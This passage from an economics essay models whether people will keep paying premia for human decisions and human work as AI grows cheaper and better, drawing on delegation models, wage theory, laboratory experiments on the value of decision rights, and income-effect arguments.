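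If p were fixed, her skill would settle at one level. When p responds to results, she ends up either doing everything herself with full skill or delegating everything and losing her skill entirely, depending on where she starts. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person who also starts at 0.5 keeps her skill if she initially delegates less than a third of her tasks and loses it if she delegates more. A better AI lowers this threshold, and as θa approaches 1, almost every starting point leads to the loss of skill. Even someone with a skill of 0.99 would lose her skill, although a perfect AI improves her results by only 0.0001.

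Huang and Vishnoi then add a fixed perceived cost λ to each delegated task. It could stand for a person's concern for her own future skill, or for an institution that makes needless delegation inconvenient. The delegation equation becomes

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)² − λ].

She now reacts to the AI as if its loss were larger by λ, and so as if it were less skilled. A perfect AI has zero loss, but she reacts to it as if its skill were 1 − √λ.

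| λ | Apparent skill of a perfect AI | A person at that skill level keeps it if she delegates less than (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |

A fixed λ still has an effect however good the AI becomes, because the loss always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much better the AI can be. With λ = 0.25, people with access to a perfect AI are as well placed to keep their skill as people with access to an AI of skill 0.5 are when λ = 0. At λ = 1, nobody with any skill would drift towards delegation.

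In this model, λ acts as a fixed-sum premium measured in quality instead of money. A percentage premium would multiply the AI's loss by 1+π, which again changes nothing for a perfect AI because its loss is zero. If the value of the AI's work could grow without limit, a fixed λ would fail too.

The model generously assumes that enough practice takes anyone to perfect skill. If practice could raise skill only to 0.9, people would need a λ above 0.01 to hold out against a perfect AI, even if they had hardly begun to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a description of how the process behaves, not as a calibrated forecast. It does imply that R can grow even if the AI never improves again, because people who stop practising could fall further behind it.

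### When the human's price falls

Ana's adviser needs $240 for a plan because other clients would pay him about that much for his time. If those clients also switch to AI, their offers disappear, and he may accept less. The least he would accept is called his reservation wage.

At an AI price of $20, Ana's limit was $25 with the percentage premium and $70 with the fixed sum. If the plan takes him four hours, those limits come to $6.25 and $17.50 an hour. As long as his reservation wage is below her offer, he stays in work, and her premium affects only how much he earns. When the AI becomes free, the fixed sum still pays him $12.50 an hour, while the percentage pays nothing.

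A low reservation wage can therefore preserve human decision-making for some time, but as badly paid work. Volunteers already run sports clubs and sit on local committees, and people with a comfortable income from other sources might be glad to act as judges or advisers for very little. Others would rather stay at home than work for $12.50, and a generous public income would probably increase their number.

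The most developed account of where wages would settle is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that computers become able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the total amount of computing, Q, grows without limit. For each type of work, α is the amount of computing needed to replicate an hour of human work, so that hour adds as much to output as α extra units of computing. If one unit of computing adds $2 to output and an AI needs 30 units to replicate an hour of the adviser's work, his hour is worth $60. No employer would pay more, because the AI would be cheaper, and competition between employers stops the wage from staying below $60.

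Once computers can do all essential work, output takes the form

Y = A · (Q + H),

where A is what a unit of computing adds to output and H is all human work measured in the computing it saves. Wages depend on A and on α, and not on Q, so they stop growing while the economy continues to grow. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that computers might in the long run perform 10^54. At the top of the range, eight billion brains come to less than one part in 10^26 of that total. Today the comparison goes the other way, since he puts all existing computers at about 10^21 operations a second, a tiny fraction of what human brains perform on the same estimates.

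This undermines two premises of the argument against percentage premiums. The human's price falls until a human and an AI cost the same for the same result, so R settles at 1 in the work that people end up doing. General progress in AI also doesn't push R back up. If an AI came to need half as much computing for every task, each unit of computing would also produce twice as much, and the two changes would cancel out, leaving wages unchanged. Wages would fall only in work where AI improved faster than elsewhere.

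When R is 1, a premium of any size is enough for a buyer to prefer a human. If people cared about having human judges but not human bookkeepers, judging would pay more, and workers would presumably move into it. But the number of workers would still be limited, so the human share of all work would go to zero as computing grew.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He expects all bottleneck work to become automated, including decision-making, logistics and national security. Supplementary work includes judicial work and hospitality, and some of it may remain entirely human because computing has more valuable uses. Workers in those jobs would earn less than the computing cost of replacing them. By this classification, people could still decide court cases while AI made most other decisions.

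He also considers whether only a person can supply a "human touch". He answers that enough extra computing could make up for the difference, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This treats the preference as an exchange rate between human work and computing, which makes α larger. If satisfying a client who liked having a human adviser took 40 units of computing instead of 30, the adviser's hour would be worth $80.

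Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the comment published with Restrepo's paper, doubt that such an exchange rate always exists. They argue that nobody watches sport to see computers succeed at it, because human struggle and achievement are part of its value. They don't think this threatens his conclusion about growth, since an economy can grow forever by automating only some of its tasks. Their doubt matters more for control, because computing costs would not limit wages for decisions that people refused to accept from a machine.

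Their larger objection is about demand. Restrepo's formula combines how the economy produces goods with how much people value them, and it assumes that doubling every input doubles the total value. Thompson and colleagues point out that this doesn't account for people having enough of something, buying different things as they get richer, or valuing some goods for having more of them than others do. Because the model leaves out these ways a human share might survive, it can't be used to rule them out.

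Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI, since a group of workers could always cut themselves off and produce as before. As he acknowledges, this argument fails if the workers need land, energy or something else that the AI economy is competing for. Thompson and colleagues add that today's economy is already partly automated, so the proof doesn't show that workers would gain from moving to full automation. They also warn that owners of AI might acquire enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

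Unlimited growth in computing is not guaranteed either. Thompson and colleagues show that yearly gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, and they expect algorithms to reach limits too. R is also still far below 1 on many tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite computer vision research estimating that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If computing stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling at some level above zero.

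### More decisions than people can attend to

In Restrepo's limit, people keep their jobs at an R of 1, but their share of the work shrinks toward zero because the amount of work grows and the number of people does not. The same applies to decisions, because each person has a fixed number of waking hours and paying a premium for human decisions cannot increase the total. Receiving human services also takes time.

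Epoch AI argued in an October 2026 post that the computing capacity now under construction could run more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, than the United States has workers. Suppose 200 million agents each made 100 decisions a day that a human might want to check. At one minute per decision, checking them all would take about 42 million people working eight hours a day. Ten times as many decisions would take about 420 million people. Long before then, human attention would become expensive, which would raise R even if the AI's price stayed the same.

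An organisation that insisted on a human for every decision would have to limit how many decisions it made. If it instead kept humans for the most important ones, their share of the stakes could be much larger than their share of the decisions. Suppose a fifth of decisions carry four fifths of the stakes, and the same pattern holds among the highest-stakes decisions, as in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.16. If humans make the top fraction q of decisions, ranked by stakes, their share of the stakes is about q^0.14.

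| Decisions that humans make | Human share by stakes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15% |

Each time the number of decisions grows tenfold while human attention stays the same, the share of decisions that people make falls by nine tenths, but their share weighted by stakes falls by only about a quarter. Both shares still go to zero, but the weighted share falls slowly enough to leave people with a substantial part for a long time. This assumes that people can tell which decisions have the highest stakes. If an AI sorts the decisions, it has the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

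People can also make each decision cover more cases. Once a year, Ana could decide to hold no more than 60 percent of her savings in shares and let the AI make a thousand trades within that limit. She would make only about a thousandth of the decisions, but hers would probably affect her retirement more than any single trade.

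## How large the measured premia are

Ana's 25 percent premium is an invented figure. In experiments where keeping control cost real money, participants gave up between about 7 and 22 percent of the result on average. In most of these experiments, the alternative was to hand the decision to another person. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used an AI as the alternative in a market for computer games and found no premium for human designers distinguishable from zero.

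### Betting on oneself

In the quiz experiment, Owens and colleagues calculated from the participants' own estimates that people interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. The participants did so in 64.9 percent. On balance, the wish for control changed about one decision in twelve, and it cost the average participant the 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings mentioned earlier.

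The participants also overestimated their own chances. In the working-paper version, Owens and colleagues found that participants were 20 percent more likely to bet on themselves than money-maximisers who judged their chances accurately would be. Of that excess, 34 percent could be explained only by a control premium, so overconfidence may account for as much as the other two thirds. The two are easy to confuse when only the bets are observed. The difference matters when the alternative is an AI, because a person who keeps a decision in the belief that she is better at it has a reason to switch once she learns otherwise, while someone who pays for control itself doesn't.

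### The price of a decision right

Bartling and colleagues used a task that involved more decisions than a quiz bet. A "principal" held the right to run a project and could pass that right to an "agent". Whoever ended up with the right chose between two versions of the project, one better for the principal and one better for the agent. They also chose the chance of success, at a cost that rose steeply with the chance. In one of the ten games, the principal received 220 points if her version succeeded, 190 if the agent's did, and 100 if the project failed. A 60 percent chance of success cost 36 points.

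The principal had to state the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent take over. If she cared only about her average earnings, she would choose a 60 percent chance of success when she kept control, earning 136 points on average. She would also accept any agent who chose at least 40 percent, which earns her the same 136. If she instead requires at least 60 percent from the agent, she is indifferent between keeping control for 136 points and giving it up for 154. The right to decide is then worth 18 points to her, a premium of 13 percent.

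Averages can mislead here because some people dislike risk and some care about what the other player earns. Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries, one for keeping control and one for giving it up. Later in the session, the principals saw all these lotteries in random order, with no hint of where they came from, and stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each, known as its certainty equivalent. Attitudes to risk and to the other player affect both stages alike, but only the first involves a decision right. If a principal was indifferent between keeping and giving up control in the first stage but later gave the delegation lottery a higher certainty equivalent, the difference is what the right was worth to her.

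The 69 principals, drawn mainly from students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average, a sacrifice share of about 14 percent. The decision right had a positive value for 83 percent of them, and its average value was positive in all ten games. The gap was only 7.1 percent when Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of their certainty equivalents, so the size of the premium depends a good deal on the measure used.

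In a separate task, 91 percent of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own winnings, so participants were not paying merely to be involved. They valued the right to decide more when their interests agreed with the agent's, although control is more useful when interests conflict. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits the other person. If this carries over to AI, making AI systems more faithful to their users' wishes would not by itself remove the desire to decide.

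Five of the ten games repeated the other five with every amount doubled, and the value of the decision right roughly doubled too. Bartling and colleagues conclude that this value is not a small fixed sum. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, also found in a laboratory experiment that the value depends on the stakes and on risk.

This doesn't establish a percentage premium, because the doubling applied to what the decision was worth, and the AI's price can fall while the stakes stay the same. An insurer willing to give up 8 percent of the stakes would pay up to $80 extra for a human to review a $1,000 claim, so it would keep the $50 reviewer even if an equally accurate AI were free. On a $500 claim, it would pay up to $40 extra and would switch once the AI cost less than $10. A premium that grows with the stakes therefore acts like a fixed sum when AI only gets cheaper,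 but not when its results keep improving.

### Keeping control from a machine

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan, again with students, and analysed 274 principals. Some faced a human agent, as before. Others faced a bot that chose its chance of success at random, or a bot that chose on behalf of a human who had no say. The bot's poor choices shouldn't distort the result, because the method relies on the principal's own threshold for handing over the decision.

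Across countries and groups, the value of control was 13 to 25 percent of the average value of the two lotteries, or a sacrifice share of roughly 12 to 22 percent. Principals who faced only a bot still valued control, at 36.5 points in France (about 90 euro cents) and 40.9 in Japan. Because nobody can hold power over a bot or resent it for having a will of its own, Ferreira and colleagues attribute this value to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They found no significant positive role for independence from other people or for power over them. They note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, who used a different design, found that people did value independence.

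A premium for self-reliance therefore does little for Ana's adviser, who would take the decision out of her hands just as an AI would.

The comparison between the human agent and the bot is more relevant to the human agent's prospects. Japanese principals valued control at about 41 points when the alternative was a bot and only 19 when it was a person, so they were much more willing to let a person decide. French principals valued it at 37 points against a bot and 41 against a person, which suggests, if anything, a slight preference for the bot. Each group had only 43 to 58 principals, and a bot that picks numbers at random is a poor stand-in for a capable AI. Still, the contrast between the two countries suggests that a preference for human deciders, as distinct from a preference for deciding oneself, may vary a lot from place to place.

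### Games designed by people and by an AI

Conlon and Schwardmann ran their market in the summer of 2026 with 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 games. In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started from plain black-and-white versions of familiar games, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds to tell an AI coding agent what to change. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, without testing or revising the game. In a "human-designed" game, therefore, a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote the code.

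Each designer then stated the most she would pay to play another participant's game, or one of the AI's, for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A randomly drawn price determined whether she bought it, so it was best to answer honestly, and the money came out of her earnings. Conlon and Schwardmann later recruited 180 creative professionals who only designed games and 549 people who only bought them.

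In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. The professionals' games also fetched less than the AI's. At equal prices, the AI's advantage ratio was about 1.27, and a buyer would have sacrificed 21 percent of the value by choosing a human-designed game. Someone with the average sacrifice share from the quiz experiment would have chosen the AI's game.

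Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers cared who had designed a game, apart from how good it was. They randomly assigned buyers to see the games with or without labels showing whether the designer was human. If buyers valued human design for its own sake, the AI's lead should have been smaller with labels. Across all the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79).

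Blind buyers couldn't tell who had designed a game. They put the probability of a human designer at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones. Buyers who saw labels remembered them correctly for 93 percent of games, so inattention doesn't explain the result either. Telling some of these buyers that their payment would go to the human designer made no detectable difference.

But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a premium like those in the earlier experiments. A p-value of 0.79 on a difference of 0.8 cents implies a standard error of about 3 cents, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the labels runs from about 5 cents in the AI's favour to about 7 cents in the humans' favour. The earlier premia of 8 to 15 percent would be 3 to 6 cents on a 37-cent game, which is within that interval. In the first study alone, the labels narrowed the AI's lead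 by 4.3 cents, or 12 percent of the price of a human-designed game, though this may also be chance (p = 0.33). The pooled data make a premium much above 18 percent unlikely for these buyers and games.

Several features of the market should have helped the human designers. In the first study, the buyers had just designed games themselves and knew the work involved, and the AI had only one attempt per game. But people designed these games in minutes and played them for about a minute, for small amounts of money. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their findings extend to star musicians and authors or to scientific research, and think familiarity between maker and customer might bring out a preference that a label does not. Buyers also had no exclusive claim on a game. Imas and co-authors examine exclusivity in separate experiments.

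A game designer has no authority over the player, either, so the market was a test of whether human design is a human-intrinsic good, not of whether people would pay to have a human judge them or choose their medical treatment.

Before seeing the AI's work, the amateur designers expected their own games to beat it by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. If people prefer human work because they are overconfident about its quality, seeing the AI's work once may be enough to end that preference.

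### Preferences by domain

The games cover one kind of product. For nine areas of life, respondents to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Domain | Average rating | Wanted the AI to do none of it | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
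| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine and mental health the lowest. Personal finance, which includes decisions like Ana's, averaged near the middle because nearly as many people wanted to hand over everything as wanted to hand over nothing. Any single premium for financial advice would describe few of them well.

The survey doesn't show whether the 32 percent who wanted no AI in mental health would refuse it at any price, because they gave up nothing by saying so. If they would, they are the kind of committed group that stops the human share of decisions from going to zero. But some of their reluctance probably reflects doubts about quality, which could fade if AI got visibly better. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02), and of all the factors in the survey's main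 statistical model, trust in the AI had the strongest link with how much they wanted to hand over to it.

The survey's questions about money were only about the AI, not a human alternative. The median respondent would pay $10 once for an automated version of a task, and 44 percent of answers for mental health were zero. A person who would pay nothing for an AI counsellor may also be unwilling to pay extra for a human one.

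### What the premia are worth in time

The switching-time formula turns these percentages into dates. Suppose a human and an AI start at the same cost per unit of result, and the AI's relative cost then falls tenfold a year, which is within the range of the price estimates given earlier. For a sacrifice share φ,

halvings until the switch = log2(1 / (1 − φ))

days until the switch = 365 · ln(1 / (1 − φ)) / ln 10.

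| Experiment | Sacrifice share φ | Most the person will pay, relative to the AI's price | Halvings | Days at a tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | 8% to 15% | 1.09 to 1.18 times | 0.12 to 0.23 | 13 to 26 |
| Bartling and colleagues | 14% | 1.17 times | 0.22 | 24 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 12% to 22% | 1.14 to 1.29 times | 0.19 to 0.36 | 21 to 40 |

At the slowest rate in those estimates, a factor of 1.6 a year, falling prices would offset the 8 to 15 percent premium from the quiz experiment in about two to four months.

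These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. They combine a price trend for AI models with the premium people paid to keep control rather than give it to a quiz partner or a bot, and nobody observed the same person facing both. Few real tasks cost the same today whether a person or an AI does them, since AI is already far cheaper for some and can't yet do others. The formula also treats the premium as a share of the AI's price, although in the doubled games it grew with the stakes.

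The average also hides how much premia vary between people. In Zurich the standard deviation across principals was 15.6 percent, almost as large as the average, and 16 percent of principals put a negative value on the right to decide. Once the advantage ratio is large, the human share depends on the few people with extreme premia. If one person in a thousand would pay a thousand times the AI's price, a sample of 69 would probably not include any such person.

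### Advantage ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000

Even if she had taken part, the experiment could not have identified her. In the games that Bartling and colleagues designed and Ferreira and colleagues reused, the best an agent could offer was certain success. In the game where this was worth most, the principal could earn 164 points on average by keeping control and 260 by giving it up, a ratio of about 1.6. Principals in Zurich who would have refused even certain success could only set the highest possible threshold, as principals did in 1.9 percent of cases. The experiment cannot show whether those who would have refused certain success would have given up control at a ratio of 2 or refused at any ratio.

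In the games market the average ratio was 1.27. None of these experiments tested whether a premium holds at ratios of 10, 100 or 1,000, which are the ones that matter for the pessimistic argument. Taken literally, a limit of 1.18 means that the person switches to the alternative long before the ratio reaches 10. But the researchers measured that limit only once, when the alternative was about as good as the person's own decision, and it may change. After watching an AI do ten times better for years, people might care less about deciding for themselves, or they might care more if they have become richer or human decisions have become rare.

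An experiment could test part of this. One group of participants would earn $1 by making a decision themselves, or $10, $100 or $1,000 by leaving it to an AI, with a lottery selecting the few who are actually paid. A second group would earn $1 either way, but would pay 50 cents to decide for themselves and 5 cents, half a cent or nothing to use the AI. If people's premia are a fixed share of the AI's price, both groups should give up control at the same ratio. If premia grow with the stakes, most people in the first group should hand over the decision as its value rises, while anyone in the second group who would pay 50 cents to decide should keep doing so even when the AI is free.

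## Preferences for human control that strengthen with income

The laboratory experiments on control paid small sums in a single session, so they can't show whether people would give up more money for a human decision if they became far richer. They plausibly would, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a multimillionaire than to someone struggling to pay rent, even if both care equally about who decides their court case.

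Economists express this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Let c be what she consumes in a year, with her present level set to 1. The curvature, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as she gets richer: each doubling of c divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. The usual function with this property is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1.

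Now add a fixed bonus, v, that she enjoys when a human makes the decision. If she would have c with the human and R times as much with the AI, she keeps the human as long as

u(c) + v ≥ u(Rc).

With γ = 1, ln(Rc) equals ln R + ln c, so her income cancels and the condition becomes R ≤ e^v. Her limit is the same at every income, which is a fixed percentage premium with 1+π = e^v. Assuming that a buyer's percentage premium stays the same as she gets richer therefore amounts to assuming logarithmic utility.

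For any other γ, her limit is

R* = [1 + (1 − γ) · v · c^(γ−1)]^(1/(1−γ)).

If γ is below 1, extra money keeps much of its value, so the limit falls towards 1 as she gets richer and eventually a tiny advantage wins her over. (At γ = 0 she would forgo the same amount of money at any income, which is a fixed-sum premium.) If γ is above 1, the limit rises with income. For γ = 2 it simplifies to

R* = 1 / (1 − vc),

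so the sacrifice share, φ, equals vc and doubles when her income does. These are the limits for a bonus of 0.13.

| Income (c) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 2.1 |
| 7.7 | 1.05 | 1.14 | unlimited |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.14 | unlimited |

At an income of 1, the three columns are almost identical and all fit the laboratory premiums, so an experiment that tests people once can't show which column describes them.

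The unlimited entries arise because there is a limit to how much utility money can add. When γ is 2, u(c) is −1/c, which rises towards zero but never reaches it, so even infinite wealth would add only 1/c to the utility of a person with income c. At an income of about 7.7, 1/c is 0.13, the same as her bonus for human control, so from that income upwards no AI result is good enough to make her switch. Unlike a preference worth a fixed percentage or a fixed sum, this one can survive even if the AI's results improve forever.

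If her income grows by 2 percent a year, she reaches 7.7 after about a century. At 10 percent she needs 21 years, and at 30 percent about 8. An AI whose results start level with the human's and double every year would pass her limit of 1.15 in less than three months. She would therefore hand over the decision early and want it back years or decades later. By then few people may still be able to make it well, since people in Huang and Vishnoi's model lose the skills they stop practising.

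### Where the extra income comes from

In these formulas, c is what the person has if the human decides, so growth that depends on letting the AI decide doesn't raise it. If all of Ana's income came from her retirement plan, and the AI could double that income every year while her adviser could not, her c would stay at 1 and her limit at 1.15.

Her income therefore has to grow for other reasons. Suppose the adviser's plan brings in 1 and other sources bring in 3. With γ = 2 and v = 0.13, she would keep him until the AI's plan could bring in 5.3 times as much as his, raising her total income from 4 to 8.3. If other sources brought in 7, she would keep him however much the AI's plan could bring in.

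One retiree can live like this because other people's use of AI makes the rest of her income grow, but a whole society has no such outside source of growth. If it kept humans in charge of the research, investment and management that produce its growth, it might never become rich enough to develop a strong preference for human control. This income effect is therefore most useful for preserving human control over decisions that people can keep making without slowing growth much, such as setting criminal sentences or running a school.

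The condition is easier to meet when the AI only gets cheaper, because then the most she can lose is the human's fee. With the same γ and v, she would pay a human up to

vc / (1 + vc)

of her income even if the AI were free. That is 12 percent at an income of 1, 34 percent at 4 and half at 7.7. Her spending on human deciders could therefore keep pace even if their fees rose as fast as everyone's income. With γ = 1 the share would stay at 12 percent.

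### The comparison with health

Economists have used the same mechanism to explain why rich countries spend so much on medicine. The United States spent 5.2 percent of its resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. Hall and Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that this increase could be a sensible response to growing income. They reasoned that a third car adds little for someone who already has two, while another year of life gives that person more time to enjoy everything.

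Their simplest model multiplies life expectancy, x, by the utility of each year:

lifetime utility = x · [b + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)].

The constant b is the part of a year's value that doesn't depend on consumption. In money, a year of life is then worth

b · c^γ − c / (γ − 1).

If b and γ are both 2, a year of life is worth one year's income to a person with an income of 1, three years' income to a person with an income of 2, and seven years' income to a person with an income of 4. The best share of spending to devote to health therefore rises with income, and in most of Hall and Jones's projections it exceeds 30 percent by the middle of this century.

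Hall and Jones consider a γ above 1 likely, and their figures give this some support. They estimate that saving the life of one more person in her early forties cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, in constant dollars. That cost rose twelvefold while resources per person roughly tripled. If the country spent roughly the right amount on health in both years, the value of a life grew a little more than twice as fast as income, which is about what a γ of 2 would produce. That condition may not hold, because Hall and Jones calculate what a society ought to spend and leave out the insurance rules that affect what it does spend.

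The bonus v represents a value of human control that money can't replace, as b does for life. The evidence for b is much stronger, because people everywhere pay to stay alive, whereas we are assuming that v stays at 0.13 while a person's income rises eightfold. Bartling and colleagues found that a decision right roughly doubled in value when the stakes doubled, so v probably also depends on the stakes of the decision. That would help human control survive if richer people also face higher-stakes decisions.

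In Hall and Jones's model, people spend more on health as they get richer because the value of extra consumption falls faster than the returns to medicine diminish. If nobody could live past 100 whatever doctors did, spending on health would stop rising. Similarly, people may give up more consumption to keep human control as they get richer. But they might still give up control if AI offered longer lives instead of more consumption, because in the model longer lives become more valuable relative to consumption as income grows.

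Imagine that human doctors give a person x years, that AI doctors would give her R times as many, and that she enjoys the bonus v in each year under human care. She stays with the human doctors while

R ≤ 1 + v / u(c).

Now u(c), the value of a year including b, is in the denominator, and it rises with income. With b = 2, γ = 2 and v = 0.13, someone who expects 80 years from human medicine would turn down about 10 extra years at an income of 1 but only about 5 if she were extremely rich. The life-expectancy ratio at which she would switch to AI falls toward 1 + v/b, or 1.065, so her preference is again close to a fixed percentage. Because of the curvature of u, she values a longer life more as she gets richer, even as she becomes indifferent to a larger AI-managed fortune. A preference that grows with income therefore protects human control over money much better than human control over medicine.

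### Why human services might gain ground

Most evidence on whether people's taste for human involvement strengthens with income comes from what richer people and richer countries buy. Imas bases his case for a large relational sector on how spending has shifted in the past. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, and people could eat only so much of it, so they spent more on manufactured goods and later on services. He expects AI to do to other commodities what machines did to food. He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

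Spending can move in this way through a price effect, when some goods get cheaper relative to others, or an income effect, when people get richer. The income effect would change what people bought even at constant relative prices. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated the two using data on 39 countries since the Second World War and on households in the United States and India. In a 2020 version of the paper, income effects account for over 73 percent of the movement of workers between sectors that the model predicts.

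Comin and colleagues found that rising income kept changing what people spent money on even as they got rich, whereas many earlier models assumed that this effect fades. When they split their data on rich countries into a poorer and a richer half, the relationship between income and the balance of spending had statistically the same slope in both. If the taste for human decisions behaved like the taste for services, it could keep strengthening at incomes far above today's.

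Their demand function also allows a rough test of whether an income effect could keep up with cheaper AI. Applied to human and AI decisions, it gives

human quantity / AI quantity = constant · R^(−σ) · (real income)^δ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and δ measures how much more strongly the demand for human decisions grows with income. The human share of quantity holds steady only if δ times the growth rate of income is at least σ times the growth rate of R. If the AI's relative cost falls tenfold a year while incomes rise by 2 percent, δ has to be about 116 times σ. With σ = 1, each 1 percent rise in income would then have to triple the ratio of human to AI decisions, which is absurd. If AI made people richer as fast as it got cheaper, δ would only need to equal σ. So the income effect can keep up only where cheap AI quickly turns into higher incomes, and the slower that happens,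 the more human decision-making disappears in the meantime.

The growth of services is also weaker evidence about consumers than it looks. A manufacturer that closes its accounting department and hires an outside firm makes the service sector bigger, even if nobody's tastes have changed. *Whose Households?* (Gan 2026) traces services in 76 economies to the final buyers who pay for them. Between 1995 and 2018, the share paid for by a country's own households fell in 61 of them. In the median economy, Gan attributes 73 percent of the growth in the service share to changes in how production works and in what investors and foreign customers buy. He does find that services make up more of household demand as income rises, but this income effect isn't the main reason service sectors grew over this period. His figures leave out education and health care, which account for much of the work that Imas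 has in mind.

"Services" is an imprecise measure of human involvement because it includes software and bank transfers. Imas also gives more specific evidence. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote Forethought's essay on human-intrinsic goods, shows that even a weak taste for human goods can have a large effect. The consumer in his example, described earlier, could live happily on machine goods alone, yet the share of her spending that goes to human goods approaches 100 percent if machine goods multiply while human work stays fixed. Once she has plenty of machine goods, each doubling of their quantity cuts the value of another one by more than half, so her total spending on them shrinks. Logarithmic utility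 is again the borderline case, in which a doubling cuts the value by exactly half.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. Suppose there are 5 units of machine goods and 1 of human goods per person, and the average budget is 1. Machine goods then cost about 0.1 each and human goods about 0.5. A person with a budget below 0.38 buys no human goods. Human goods take 52 percent of an average budget, 68 percent of one twice as large and 81 percent of one ten times as large. The share levels off at around five sixths as budgets grow.

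Trammell argues that standard growth models hide this possibility because they assume a single kind of output, which can become either machines or consumer goods at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, human work keeps its share of income only if it is a bottleneck both in building machines and in pleasing customers. Without it, robots that can build robots can multiply rapidly while the number of human performers stays the same, and the performers can still end up with most of the income.

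### Trammell's case against his own example

Trammell shows that labour's share could rise to 100 percent but argues that it probably won't. One reason is that other things besides human work will stay scarce. Natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and patented products could all take a growing share of spending, as could whatever people use to win contests such as lawsuits and wars. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, while wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent, so human performers have no obvious head start if abundance shifts spending towards whatever remains scarce.

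People may also want some machine-made things without limit. Trammell's clearest case is a utilitarian who can use capital to create happy artificial minds and values each additional mind as much as the last. Her γ for money, which measures curvature, is therefore close to zero. If she also valued human control, she would give up a fixed sum for it, which would become a trivial share of her fortune as it grew. Trammell also mentions longer life and changes to the brain that would let people experience more wellbeing. Someone who wants these things badly enough always has a use for more money.

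### The cost of time

Human services also take time, and time gets more valuable when there are better ways to spend it. Trammell adjusts his consumer's satisfaction to

(1 − L) · N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of her time that she spends on a human-intrinsic good, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Each hour with a human is an hour without them. If N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, she wants no human goods at all, even free ones. With N = 2, this happens once K exceeds about 0.7. With N = 0.5 it never happens, so the result depends on how good the machine-made experience gets.

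Trammell compares this to travel. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and he thinks rich people with that preference wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Limited appetite, stamina and space at home have the same effect, since eating a meal cooked by a person means giving up a better one cooked by a machine. A producer could try to get around this by keeping a human for one trivial step, but Trammell doubts that a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch would satisfy anyone's wish for a human touch.

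This argument applies especially to the wish to make one's own decisions. If Ana draws up her own retirement plan, she might spend twenty evenings on it, and she gives up more for each one as the alternatives improve. Having another human decide takes far less of her time. She could talk to an adviser for an hour, and citizens spend no time on most of the decisions that human judges and ministers make. Delay still matters, though, because a defendant who could have an AI verdict this afternoon may not want to wait eight months for a human one.

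### New things to buy

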